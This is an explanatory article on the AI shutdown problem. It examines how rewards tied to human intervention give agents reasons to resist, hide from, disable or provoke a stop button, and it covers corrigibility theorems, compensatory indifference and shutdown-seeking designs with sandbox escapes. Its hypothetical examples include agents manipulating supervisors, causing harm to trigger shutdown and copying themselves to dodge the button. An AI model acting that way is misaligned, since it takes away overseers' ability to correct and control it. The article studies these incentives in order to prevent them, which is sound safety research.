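# Incentives created when an AI's reward depends on detecting human intervention

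## How a reward comes to depend on human intervention

People who run AI systems sometimes have to intervene to stop, override or correct them while they work. Many AI systems learn or plan using a numerical score, or reward, and in some designs the reward changes when the system detects that a human has intervened. Depending on how the reward changes, the system may have an incentive to prevent an intervention, provoke one or detect one wrongly. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, traces the first technical proposal for removing this incentive to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

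### A robot with a stop button

A warehouse robot that carries parcels, and that staff can stop with a button on the wall, is an example of an agent. It receives observations (camera images, a signal from the button) and takes actions (drive, turn, lift). Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. A reward is a number it receives along the way, such as 10 for each parcel it delivers. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. A utility function similarly assigns a number to each whole course of events, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

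Expected value is the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability. If the robot has an 80% chance of delivering a parcel for a reward of 10 and a 20% chance of getting no reward because someone stops it, the trip's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The button can matter even if the reward doesn't mention it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe incentives as secondary objectives that an agent's goal and its environment produce together. A robot that scores only for parcels scores less while it is standing still, which is enough to give it an incentive to avoid being stopped, even without an instinct for survival.

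### From the supervisor's decision to the robot's score

Suppose the robot is heading for a stack of glass. A supervisor notices, decides that it must stop, and presses a button that sends a radio signal to a receiver on the robot. The score changes only when the robot's software registers that someone has ordered a stop. This registering, called recognition, comes near the end of the chain, and any earlier step can fail. The supervisor may be looking the other way, for example, or the button may jam. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an arrangement in which a control centre keeps sending messages and the agent treats their absence as a press of the stop button, so the agent can't distinguish a dead radio from a deliberate stop.

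*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalizes a chain like this as a causal model. The agent's first action influences whether the human asks it to shut down, the request influences the agent's later decision whether to obey, that decision influences whether the system actually shuts down, and the shutdown influences how well things go for the human. The paper's example is a chatbot trained with rewards for the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to leave, or open a new chat window after the user has asked. The model also separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself. An agent that has already set up helper programs can obey and still leave them running, while a human who pulls the plug shuts the machine off whatever the agent decides.

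A designer can attach the reward to any link in the chain. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) attaches it to what the agent observes. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone while the agent makes a single observation, and the agent acts again. The payoff depends on whether the observation is one of those that mean "pressed", and has no separate term for the button itself. *RLIF* (2023), a method for training robots under human supervision, instead attaches the reward to a much earlier link, the expert's decision about when to step in.

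Where the robot could gain by interfering depends on whether its reward is tied to recognizing an intervention or to a log of the supervisor's decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general rule, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each effect. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to the reward. When the reward depends on recognition, every link from the supervisor's attention to the robot's receiver may lie on such a path. With a log, the robot gains nothing from a blocked receiver, though it may still gain by influencing the supervisor or altering the log.

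The rule can rule out an incentive, but a path on the diagram proves only that an incentive is possible, and the diagram doesn't measure its strength. The incentive also depends on the reward the agent actually receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this the observed reward and distinguishes it from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind. Causing an event becomes a means to an end when the agent can cause it and the event raises the observed reward.

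### What an action is worth when someone may intervene

A short formula covers most of the designs in this field. Write p(a) for the probability that the agent recognises an intervention if it takes action a. Write T for the task payoff, which is what the agent expects to earn if it recognises no intervention, and S for the stop payoff, which is what it expects to earn if it does recognise one. Then the expected value of the action is

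V(a) = (1 − p(a)) × T + p(a) × S.

Soares and colleagues use this expression, with different notation, in the proof of their first theorem. It can be rewritten as T − p(a) × (T − S), which makes the incentives easier to see. Both payoffs, T and S, can vary with the action, but how much the probability of an intervention matters depends only on the gap between them.

In the robot example, suppose T = 10, S = 0 and p = 0.2. The straight route then has an expected reward of 8. A detour out of the supervisor's sight takes slightly longer, which lowers T to 9, but it also reduces p to zero. Its expected reward is 9, so the robot does better by preventing the intervention. If the designer instead rewards stopping generously, with S = 15, the straight route has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. Swerving towards the glass lowers T to 9 and raises p to 0.9, which gives an expected reward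 of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.4, so the robot does better by provoking the intervention. Two theorems in the 2015 paper address how large the gap must be before such behaviour becomes worthwhile.

A robot can also gain by misperceiving interventions, because p(a) measures how often it recognizes them, not how often they occur. Disabling its receiver lowers p even if the supervisor presses the button as often as before. If being stopped gives more reward than doing the task, the robot can instead gain from a false stop signal.

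*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) covers the general case, of which stop buttons are one example. When a reward depends on some event and the agent can influence the event's probability, the agent has a motive to do so. The paper's example is a robot at a concert venue. The robot first works at the door, giving wristbands to people old enough to drink, and it loses a point whenever a human spot check, which happens 1% of the time, finds a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses one for each drink it serves to someone without. With either reward alone, the robot behaves correctly, giving wristbands to people who look old enough or serving drinks to people with wristbands. If the two rewards are added together, the robot gives everyone a wristband.

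Judging age by looks is right two times in three, so giving a wristband to someone who looks too young carries about a 0.7% risk of a penalty and almost certainly earns a point at the bar.

### Who sets the stop payoff

Designs differ a good deal in where S comes from. In the most explicit kind, the programmers write it as one branch of a two-branch utility function. One branch applies if no one presses the button and scores the agent's normal work, while the other applies if someone does and scores how well the agent suspends itself. In the simplest version from Soares and colleagues, the second branch has only two values, high for shutting down and low for anything else.

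Arbital explains why a plain shutdown routine might not be enough for an advanced agent. If the agent can rewrite its own code and its goal is still to make as many paperclips as possible, it has reason to delete the routine, because shutting down would mean fewer paperclips. Writing the shutdown into the goal gives the agent a reason to keep the routine. But the programmers then have to balance the payoff for shutting down against the payoff for making paperclips, and they cannot easily know in advance how much each will be worth.

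In a simpler design used in robotics, the training process subtracts points for interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF as treating the onset of an intervention as a negative reward. RLIF needs no other reward, so the robot is trained only to avoid interventions. This is harmless as long as the robot can avoid them only by doing the task well. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for teaching robots dexterous manipulation, adds its penalty to an ordinary reward for success. It penalises the few steps just before the human intervenes, and the last of them most, on the reasoning that earlier steps are less certain to have contributed. Only the first few interventions in an episode count, which keeps the penalties from outweighing the reward for success. In designs like these, the training software records the intervention, so the robot doesn't need to recognise it while working. The p in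 the formula is then the probability that the software logs an intervention.

Often the designer sets no payoff for being stopped. The agent is rewarded for its task, and an interruption keeps it from earning more. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test environment of this kind. An agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, in an episode of at most 100 steps. Its direct path runs through a cell that, half the time, holds it in place until the episode ends. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a longer walk. An interrupted episode scores about −100 because the agent keeps losing the point per step that was meant to discourage delay. The direct route therefore averages −25 at best, and the highest-scoring policy is to press the button first.

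Orseau and Armstrong (2016) warned of this situation in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, where they wrote that an agent expecting reward from a sequence of actions may learn to disable the red button that humans use to interrupt it. Their remedy changes how the agent learns, so *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) classes their work as an attempt to define a policy that accepts correction rather than a reward function that favours it.

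### What a good design should achieve

The usual list of requirements comes from Soares and colleagues, who introduced the word "corrigible" for a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They ask for a utility function with five properties:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
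3. It gives no incentive to cause the press, whether directly or through other people.
4. It favours building helper or successor agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues the task its programmers gave it.

Their informal description of corrigibility adds that the system should not deceive its programmers and should repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. In short, the agent should stop when told to, neither prevent nor cause that instruction, keep the channel for it working, and otherwise do its job. They knew of no design that met all five requirements. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt still found no algorithm that fully satisfied the informal description.

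*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the list with little change. The most disputed item is the third, that an agent should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops it because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That is a fair point about an agent that finds a fault in itself and reports it, but it doesn't address an agent that makes trouble because being stopped earns more reward. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent unable to reach its own shutdown button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers would press it. A high reward for being stopped encourages both honest reports and sabotage, so there is a good case for keeping the third requirement, at least where the agent's motive is the reward.

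Carey and Everitt found a different kind of gap. An agent can lower the probability of an intervention without deceiving or disobeying anyone, by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would switch it off. They therefore require that people be able to shut the agent down at any time without the outcome being worse than neutral for them.

### What a reward favours and what a system wants

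The formula shows which behaviour would be rewarded most, but whether a real system behaves that way depends on its design. The theory of two-branch utility functions starts from an agent that maximises the function, and Arbital explicitly assumes that programmers can specify such a function. A trained system's behaviour depends instead on what it happened to learn in training.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent that learned to walk to a blue cell and collect reward there, for a total of 9,967 points per trial. After training, a human began pressing a button that moved the agent elsewhere by remote control. Fifty presses cut the total to 5,655. The agent could have disabled the button but never did. No interruption had occurred during its training, so its learned values did not reflect the loss, and walking to the button counted only as wasted effort.

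It is also a mistake to conclude that a system wants reward because it dodges its supervisor. It may have learned that being stopped lowers its reward, or it may just have picked up a habit of continuing to move. Turner (2025) argues in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that different motivations can produce identical behaviour, and that even a model's written reasoning about reward is ambiguous evidence. On this view, reward shapes a network during training, but the finished network need not have reward as its goal. Critics reply that the same training could still produce a system that models the world and plans for reward. Both views can be right about different systems. The incentives in the formula should matter most for systems capable enough to make use of them, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say of instrumental goals in general.

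A system may also have several goals, so its capability alone does not settle the question. Thorstad points out that staying switched on can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. Thorstad also uses the example of a dog to make a separate point, that an agent may prefer one thing in general and another once someone has asked it to stop. The dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but once its owner has told it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. An agent with similar preferences places less value on continuing after it has been asked to stop, so its T and S may be quite different from the numbers its designer wrote down.

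## Why unequal payoffs reward preventing or provoking a stop

When the task payoff and the stop payoff differ, interfering is worthwhile for the agent only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Soares and colleagues derived the thresholds at which this happens for an agent with a shutdown button. Others have since extended the result to more kinds of agent, or questioned how far it applies to agents that listen to people.

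### Two thresholds for the stop payoff

The trouble in their three-step model comes from the agent's first action. Its last action is easy to get right. If shutting down after a press scores more than any other action available then, an agent that has observed a press will shut down and collect the stop payoff, a fixed number c, whatever its value.

The size of c matters before the agent knows whether anyone will press the button. Adding 100 points to every outcome of a utility function changes none of the agent's choices. But with a two-branch function, the agent has to weigh points from the task branch against points from the stop branch, so adding 100 points to the stop branch alone could make a shutdown the best possible outcome.

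Theorem 1 covers any action that lowers the agent's task payoff and makes a press less likely, such as deceiving the programmers or blocking their way to the button. For each such action, there is a threshold for c below which the agent does better to prevent the press than to act normally. Theorem 2 shows that for any action that lowers the task payoff and makes a press more likely, there is a threshold for c above which the agent does better to provoke the press.

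Suppose that acting normally has a task payoff of T and that interfering lowers it by k. Write q for the probability that nobody presses the button if the agent acts normally, and δ for the amount by which interfering changes that probability. Preventing pays when

c < (T − k) − qk/δ

and provoking pays when

c > (T − k) + qk/δ.

Take the warehouse robot again. Delivering the parcel pays 10, and on the normal route a supervisor presses the button half the time. The robot can spend 1 task point on keeping out of sight, which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1, or 1 task point on swerving towards the glass, which raises it to 0.9. In both cases qk/δ is 0.5 × 1 / 0.4 = 1.25. Preventing therefore pays when c is below 9 − 1.25 = 7.75, and provoking pays when c is above 9 + 1.25 = 10.25. The expected values for three different stop payoffs are:

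| Stop payoff c | Act normally | Prevent | Provoke | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Prevent |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Act normally |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Provoke |

The safe range for c extends 2.25 points below the task payoff but only 0.25 above it, because interfering reduces the robot's task points, which count only if nobody presses the button. That reduction has a 90% chance of counting if the robot hides, but only a 10% chance if it provokes a stop. If the robot could make the press certain, the reduction would never count, and any c above 10 would be too high.

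The safe range narrows from both sides as interference takes less away from the AI's payoff. If interfering reduces the payoff by k points, the thresholds in this example are 10 − 2.25k and 10 + 0.25k. At k = 0.1, the safe range runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and as k falls to zero it shrinks to c = 10. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest, for this simple model, setting c equal to the highest available task payoff, and they note that nearby values may work when manipulation would greatly reduce the AI's payoff.

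But a fixed c may not stay right for long. If the parcel turns out to be worth 20, the thresholds move to 17.75 and 20.25, and a robot with c = 10 gains by hiding. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is indifferent to shutdown until it wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to stay on. Compensatory rewards are meant to keep the two payoffs equal as circumstances change.

An agent may also accept a large loss to get itself stopped. With c = 15, the robot gains by raising the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 even if doing so lowers the delivery's payoff from 10 to almost −10, because it expects to receive that lower payoff only a tenth of the time. Harm to bystanders doesn't affect this calculation unless the task payoff counts it, so an agent that can't reach its own button can gain by deliberately causing harm to get someone else to press it.

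The theorems prove that thresholds exist, but they don't show that any particular design is in danger, because a threshold may be far from any payoff a designer would choose. If hiding still cost 1 point but cut the chance of a press only from 0.5 to 0.45, the robot would hide only if c were below −1. Some actions that fit the description are also innocent. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a helper program obey shutdown commands, which reassures the programmers and so makes them less likely to press the button.

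### Thornley's theorem

Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility, so other kinds of agent might still leave the shutdown button alone. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a similar result from weaker assumptions.

The agent in Thornley's First Theorem can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice alters the probability of a press and nothing else, so what follows a press, or the absence of one, is the same whichever action it took. Interfering is therefore free, as it is for the robot when k is zero. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome will reliably try to prevent the press, and that one that prefers the pressed outcome will reliably try to cause it. The proof needs six assumptions about the agent:

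1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It predicts what it will do or get at the next step, and it values its present actions accordingly.
3. It is indifferent to tampering as such. Two histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button are equally good.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it regards as equally good makes no difference to it.
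5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Looking one step ahead, the agent has three actions, each leading to the same two possible outcomes but with different probabilities. It has no preference among the actions themselves, so it takes the one most likely to produce the outcome it prefers.

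The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's Second Theorem gives a reason to think such indifference will be rare. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run, so the agent prefers one run to the other in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs.

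The Third Theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to interfere. A useful agent has to be somewhat patient, and it should prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now. If it does, and if an idle step before shutdown is worth nothing to it, it will also give up the 50 facts now to delay a shutdown and then find the 101 facts. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Designers could train an agent to be impatient instead, but Thornley points out that this would make it less useful.

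Thornley treats the theorems as a guide for designers, since an agent that is certain to leave its button alone must break at least one of the assumptions. Some assumptions are poor choices to give up. For example, an agent that broke the second wouldn't look even one step ahead, and it is hard to see how it would be useful.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. A person may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Similarly, an agent could rank runs of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, such an agent would not give up anything to make itself run for longer or shorter.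 The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and Thornley and coauthors found that it works well on simple reinforcement-learning agents. Thorstad objects that this kind of training reduces performance, and wants better evidence of how much agents resist shutdown before anyone accepts that loss.

### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but adds a step before the agent chooses, in which a human may ask it to shut down. Thorstad's main objection is that this request could change both what the agent believes and what it values.

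An emphatic request changes the robot's beliefs because people usually have a reason for interrupting a machine, and emphasis suggests a serious one. Suppose the robot's stop payoff is 5, low enough that it would normally hide. After the request, it believes there is a 1% chance of an accident that it scores at −500. Its expected task payoff falls from 10 to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. If the probabilities of a press stay the same, the thresholds fall to 2.65 and 5.15, and the robot no longer gains by hiding. If it scored the accident at −1,000, it would gain by provoking the stop.

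This works only if the robot's utility function counts the accident. If it counts only parcels, the robot learns nothing from the request except that a press is more likely, which strengthens its incentive to hide.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) states the condition more generally. Clark treats the chance of a human override as a penalty that the agent subtracts from what it expects to achieve. If the agent sees overrides as pure interference, the penalty is positive and rises with the probability of an override. But the penalty can disappear if the agent expects overrides to correct something. Even an agent that is certain of its goal may expect people to catch mistakes in how it pursues that goal.

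Clark admits that the result is "nearly analytic", meaning it follows almost directly from its definitions. It gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. It still helps show where Thornley and Thorstad disagree, since much of their disagreement is about whether advanced agents will regard interruptions as corrections.

A request to stop also changes the meaning of the agent's actions. Hiding from a supervisor who has said "stop" is different from hiding from one who has said nothing. Like Thorstad's dog, an agent that cares about honouring requests will prefer a history in which someone asked it to stop and it complied. It therefore violates Thornley's third assumption, even if the request tells it nothing new about the consequences.

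The robot needs a stronger aversion to disobedience when the stakes are higher. With a stop payoff of zero, it gains 3.1 points by hiding, so an aversion worth 4 points is enough to restrain it. If the delivery is worth 100 points, it gains 39.1 points by hiding, and the same aversion is far too weak.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, run into the same difficulty. They obtain Thornley's result when preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task. Like Thorstad, they respond by letting the value of shutting down depend on what the human has asked for. To rule out evasion completely, however, they need the difference in utility between obeying and evading to be infinite, which gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible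 Agents* contains a related proof that no single reward that an agent adds up over time can meet all five requirements from Soares and colleagues across a class of environments where the agent can rewrite its own reward.

Thornley's theorem holds for agents that satisfy its assumptions, but both sides still have more to show. Anyone who uses it to argue that advanced AI will resist shutdown even when a catastrophe is coming has to show that the AI will be largely unconcerned about what people want, or badly confused about it. Thorstad points out that this is a much stronger claim than the familiar one that it is hard to make an AI always do what people want. Thorstad's dog, for example, doesn't always do what he wants, but it doesn't threaten his life.

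Thorstad, in turn, needs evidence that trained agents will care about requests strongly enough, and in enough different situations, to outweigh what they gain by carrying on. The order of events is also a problem. In Thorstad's version, the human speaks before the agent acts, so an agent that dislikes disobeying requests could avoid the conflict by preventing people from making them. Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, and respect for requests already made doesn't guarantee that.

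Thorstad also focuses mainly on cases where carrying on would lead to a catastrophe, and in those cases a request to stop is very informative. A supervisor who stops the robot to let a colleague past gives it much less reason to revise its plan.

### Penalties for resisting

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for resisting, with separate penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button, and so on. With c = 0, any penalty above 3.1 points makes hiding unprofitable for the robot, but defining what counts as resisting is harder than calculating the penalty.

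Soares and colleagues object that a penalty leaves the original motive in place. The agent would still score more if nobody stopped it, so it has an incentive to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of "deception" leaves out. They think something has already gone wrong if a system runs such a search, even if its programmers expect the search to fail. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating, when the sensible repair is to change the heating.

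Thornley raises a similar problem for training. Suppose developers train an agent in situations where it can block a person's access to the button, and they give it less reward whenever it does so. Eventually it always lets the person through. It may have learned a general aversion to interfering with the button, or only not to block access. In the second case, it could still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. Developers could train against each of these, but they still wouldn't know whether the agent would avoid the methods they had left out.

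There may be no simple definition of resisting shutdown to teach, either. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, and one that avoids it by doing good work is not, so the difference depends partly on what people want. Thornley adds that an aversion strong enough in training might be too weak later, when the agent finds an opportunity much better than any it has met before, as the robot does when the reward for the delivery is suddenly 100.

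These objections are strongest against an agent that can plan ways around a definition. A designer could probably list every way a simple warehouse robot might dodge its supervisor. Even an incomplete set of penalties helps, because penalising the ways of interfering that would otherwise lose the agent the least reward widens the safe range for c. Thornley describes a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown as a good target and a likely second line of defence, after full alignment with what people want, but doubts that developers can be sure of creating that aversion.

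### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. Such an agent has no reason to prevent a stop, and its designers get it to work by controlling its access to the shutdown button. They might lock the button in a safe and open the safe when the agent has finished its tasks. If the agent learns to crack the safe's code first, it will shut itself down, and the designers will find out that it had become dangerous.

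Goldstein and Robinson also think that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. They think giving an agent a large reward each time it presses a shutdown button in training would be much easier than training it to balance its ordinary goals precisely against shutdown. An agent that has shut down also can't go on checking whether it met its goal, whereas an agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips might count them forever in case it has made a mistake.

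This design puts the stop payoff far above the task payoff, past the robot's threshold for provoking a stop. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the agent may misbehave to get itself switched off. In their example, people want pictures of cute animals and the agent starts producing disturbing ones. They regard this as a safe way to fail, because the agent does shut down and its designers can then adjust the next version. One adjustment is a "slow shutdown", which leaves a misbehaving agent on but cuts its computing power until it can do almost nothing. Misbehaving then becomes a worse way for the agent to reach its goal of being shut down than doing the work.

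This is a reasonable answer for disturbing pictures, but less so for serious harm, which may be irreversible by the time anyone reacts. A slow shutdown deters the agent only if the agent expects people to go through with it, and after a serious incident they would have strong reason to switch the machine off completely. Goldstein and Robinson say the objection would be decisive only if nobody could design suitable barriers. They expect too much of the critics, since anyone who wants to use such an agent needs barriers that work.

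In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to make the harmless route to shutdown the easiest one. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is enough for the agent to escape it and reach a shutdown button. For instance, the designers could set up a web page that shuts the agent down after a single visit, and tell the agent about it. If the agent ever gained unrestricted web access, it would go there first. An agent that can't escape the inner sandbox falls back on a second goal, being helpful.

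Conitzer discusses many ways this could go wrong. The agent might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or launch other powerful AI systems beforehand to make sure it stays off. It might delay its shutdown while it arranges better conditions for it, or neglect its work because it spends all its time trying to escape. People might also come to depend on an agent that works well for years and then finds a way to escape.

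Conitzer also lists the assumptions needed to prove that the scheme prevents people from ever creating a dangerous AI. Every dangerous ability would have to come with a weaker one that is enough to leave the inner sandbox. Developers would have to test a system with the weaker ability before they built a dangerous one, and that system would have to press the button immediately. The developers would then have to stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the last depends more on the developers' restraint than on the agent's design.

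The sandboxes may also leave the agent an easy way to get shut down. It doesn't need any dangerous ability to be offensive or useless, and if people respond by switching it off, it has achieved its goal without leaving the inner sandbox. Conitzer's version of the goal, to shut down using the agent's own button, would rule this out if training could instil exactly that goal.

Training an agent to seek shutdown could also produce one that never shuts down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how such an agent might come to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It would then have an incentive to stay on indefinitely and keep collecting reward for those steps.

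## Paying the agent to be indifferent

A fixed stop payoff is the wrong amount if the task turns out to be worth more or less than the designers expected. A compensatory reward avoids this because the agent calculates the amount itself. If someone presses the button, the agent receives what it would have expected to earn by carrying on, so it has no reason to give anything up to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues analysed a variation on Armstrong's technique in their three-step model.

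### Deriving the compensation

Write T(a) for the task payoff after a first action a, meaning the task utility the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. Write H(a) for the shutdown utility it expects given that somebody does, before any compensation. The designers leave the task branch of the utility function alone and add a correction, f(a), to the stop branch. The stop payoff is then H(a) + f(a), and it equals the task payoff when

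f(a) = T(a) − H(a).

If p(a) is the probability of a press, the expected value of the action is

V(a) = (1 − p(a)) × T(a) + p(a) × (H(a) + T(a) − H(a)) = T(a).

The two H(a) terms cancel, and the probability of a press drops out. An action's value is therefore just its task payoff, and the agent won't give up any of that payoff to make a press more or less likely.

Suppose the warehouse robot expects 10 points for its delivery and none for shutting down, so the compensation f is 10. Hiding from the supervisor lowers both the task payoff and the compensation to 9, so hiding is worth 9 however much it reduces the chance of a button press. Swerving towards the glass is also worth 9, so the robot does best to drive normally. If the parcel turns out to be worth 20, the compensation rises to match, so nobody has to adjust the stop payoff by hand.

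The correction adds T(a), a bonus that makes up for the lost work and so removes the agent's reason to prevent a press. It also subtracts H(a), whatever the agent would have gained from the shutdown itself, which removes the reason to provoke one. For example, if shutting down were worth 15 to the robot, f would be −5.

Compensation doesn't stop the agent from shutting down. By the time it chooses its last action, its first action has already fixed the correction f(a), which adds the same amount to every remaining option, so shutting down still scores highest. This also keeps the definition from being circular, even though the correction depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on its utility function, which includes the correction. Because the correction can't affect the last choice, the agent can work out that choice first and the correction afterwards. An agent that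 acts many times needs a separate correction for each possible sequence of past events.

### Machines that ignore the button

Because V(a) equals T(a), the agent plans exactly as it would if it cared only about its task and believed that nobody would press the button. This satisfies the requirement that it otherwise do its job. Unfortunately, H(a) no longer affects its plans, so it doesn't care how well a shutdown would go.

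Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could include code that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button. Suppose including the code gives a task payoff of 9.99 and a shutdown utility of 0. Leaving it out saves a little time, which raises the task payoff to 10, but the machines would keep running after a press, giving a shutdown utility of −1,000,000. The compensation for leaving the code out is then 10 + 1,000,000. This cancels the million-point loss after a press, so the agent leaves the code out for the slightly higher task payoff.

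The same holds for any saving, however small, and any harm, however large, as long as the harm counts only in the stop branch. A harsher penalty there doesn't help, because the compensation offsets it. Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a task-maximiser until someone presses the button can't also devote task resources to keeping shutdown working. Designers would have to decide how much it should devote to this. Setting no limit is a poor choice, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that people can stop it.

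### The coin and the arm

The agent can also gain by arranging for someone or something to press the button after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points of task utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, whether the button is pressed is independent of the coin. Given no press, heads and tails are equally likely, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Given no press, heads is certain and the task payoff is 10. The compensation raises the stop payoff to 10 too, so building the arm is worth 10, even though it doesn't affect the coin.

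The agent gains because of the word "given" in the definition of T(a). The agent averages only over cases in which nobody pressed the button, and the arm removes every tails from those cases. So after tails, the agent receives compensation as though it had missed out on heads. Soares and colleagues liken this to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for encouraging people to manage the news.

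A tiny arm is harmless, but the same reasoning also favours wild gambles. An agent could stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. It would value this gamble as highly as a certain win. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after disappointing news, so that people press the button. Conversely, if the programmers tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency.

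Counterfactual reasoning removes the illusion. The agent works out what would have happened in its current case had nobody pressed the button, instead of looking only at cases without a press. After tails, the coin would still have landed tails, so the missed task payoff is zero and so is the compensation. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and if building it reduces the agent's payoff at all, the agent won't build it. Soares and colleagues suggested this remedy without working it out. They thought the construction machinery would be harder to fix, because making up for the losses from a bad shutdown is central to how the compensation works.

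### Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods

Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish three things a designer might want from indifference. The first is a reward that depends on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence that event. The second, which they call effective disbelief, is for the agent to behave as if an event could never happen. The third, which they call a seamless transition, is for the agent to change from one reward to another without preparing for the change. Several of their methods depend on whether an event is "riggable", meaning that the agent's behaviour can alter the event's probability.

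Tying a reward to an unriggable event is easy, because the agent can't influence the event even if it has a motive to. For a riggable event, one solution is the policy counterfactual, which ties the reward to what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. The concert robot gave everyone a wristband so that it could sell more drinks. Its default policy could be to check everybody's ID, which would be a bad way to run the door but works as a standard for the reward. The robot's reward at the bar then depends on whether the guest would have a wristband under that policy, which means whether the guest is old enough. The robot can't change that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

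The method needs a sensible default policy and a model of the world good enough to calculate that policy's results. It also takes away people's control, since the reward depends on an imaginary event. For example, a manager who removed a guest's wristband would only give the robot evidence about the guest's age.

The causal counterfactual keeps that control by using stand-in events that the agent can't influence. At the concert, these are the random spot checks, in which a human corrects any wrong wristbands. The robot's reward for serving drinks could count only the guests whom a human has checked. The robot then gains nothing from extra wristbands, because a human will have corrected them for every guest who counts. It still obeys wristbands at the bar, because a drink affects its reward only if a human has checked the guest, in which case the wristband must be right.

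Suitable stand-ins may be hard to find. They have to be statistically independent of the rewards attached to them, and the agent must never be able to rule all of them out. If the robot could tell that no human had checked a guest, it would have no reason to serve that guest correctly.

To produce effective disbelief in an event, designers only need to give the agent the same fixed reward whenever the event happens, whatever the agent has done. The agent can then ignore the event when planning. For example, an agent whose reward is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, as if it were certain of tails, even though its beliefs about the coin stay accurate. Similarly, the concert robot can behave as if a human will check every guest if it gets a reward of zero whenever no human does.

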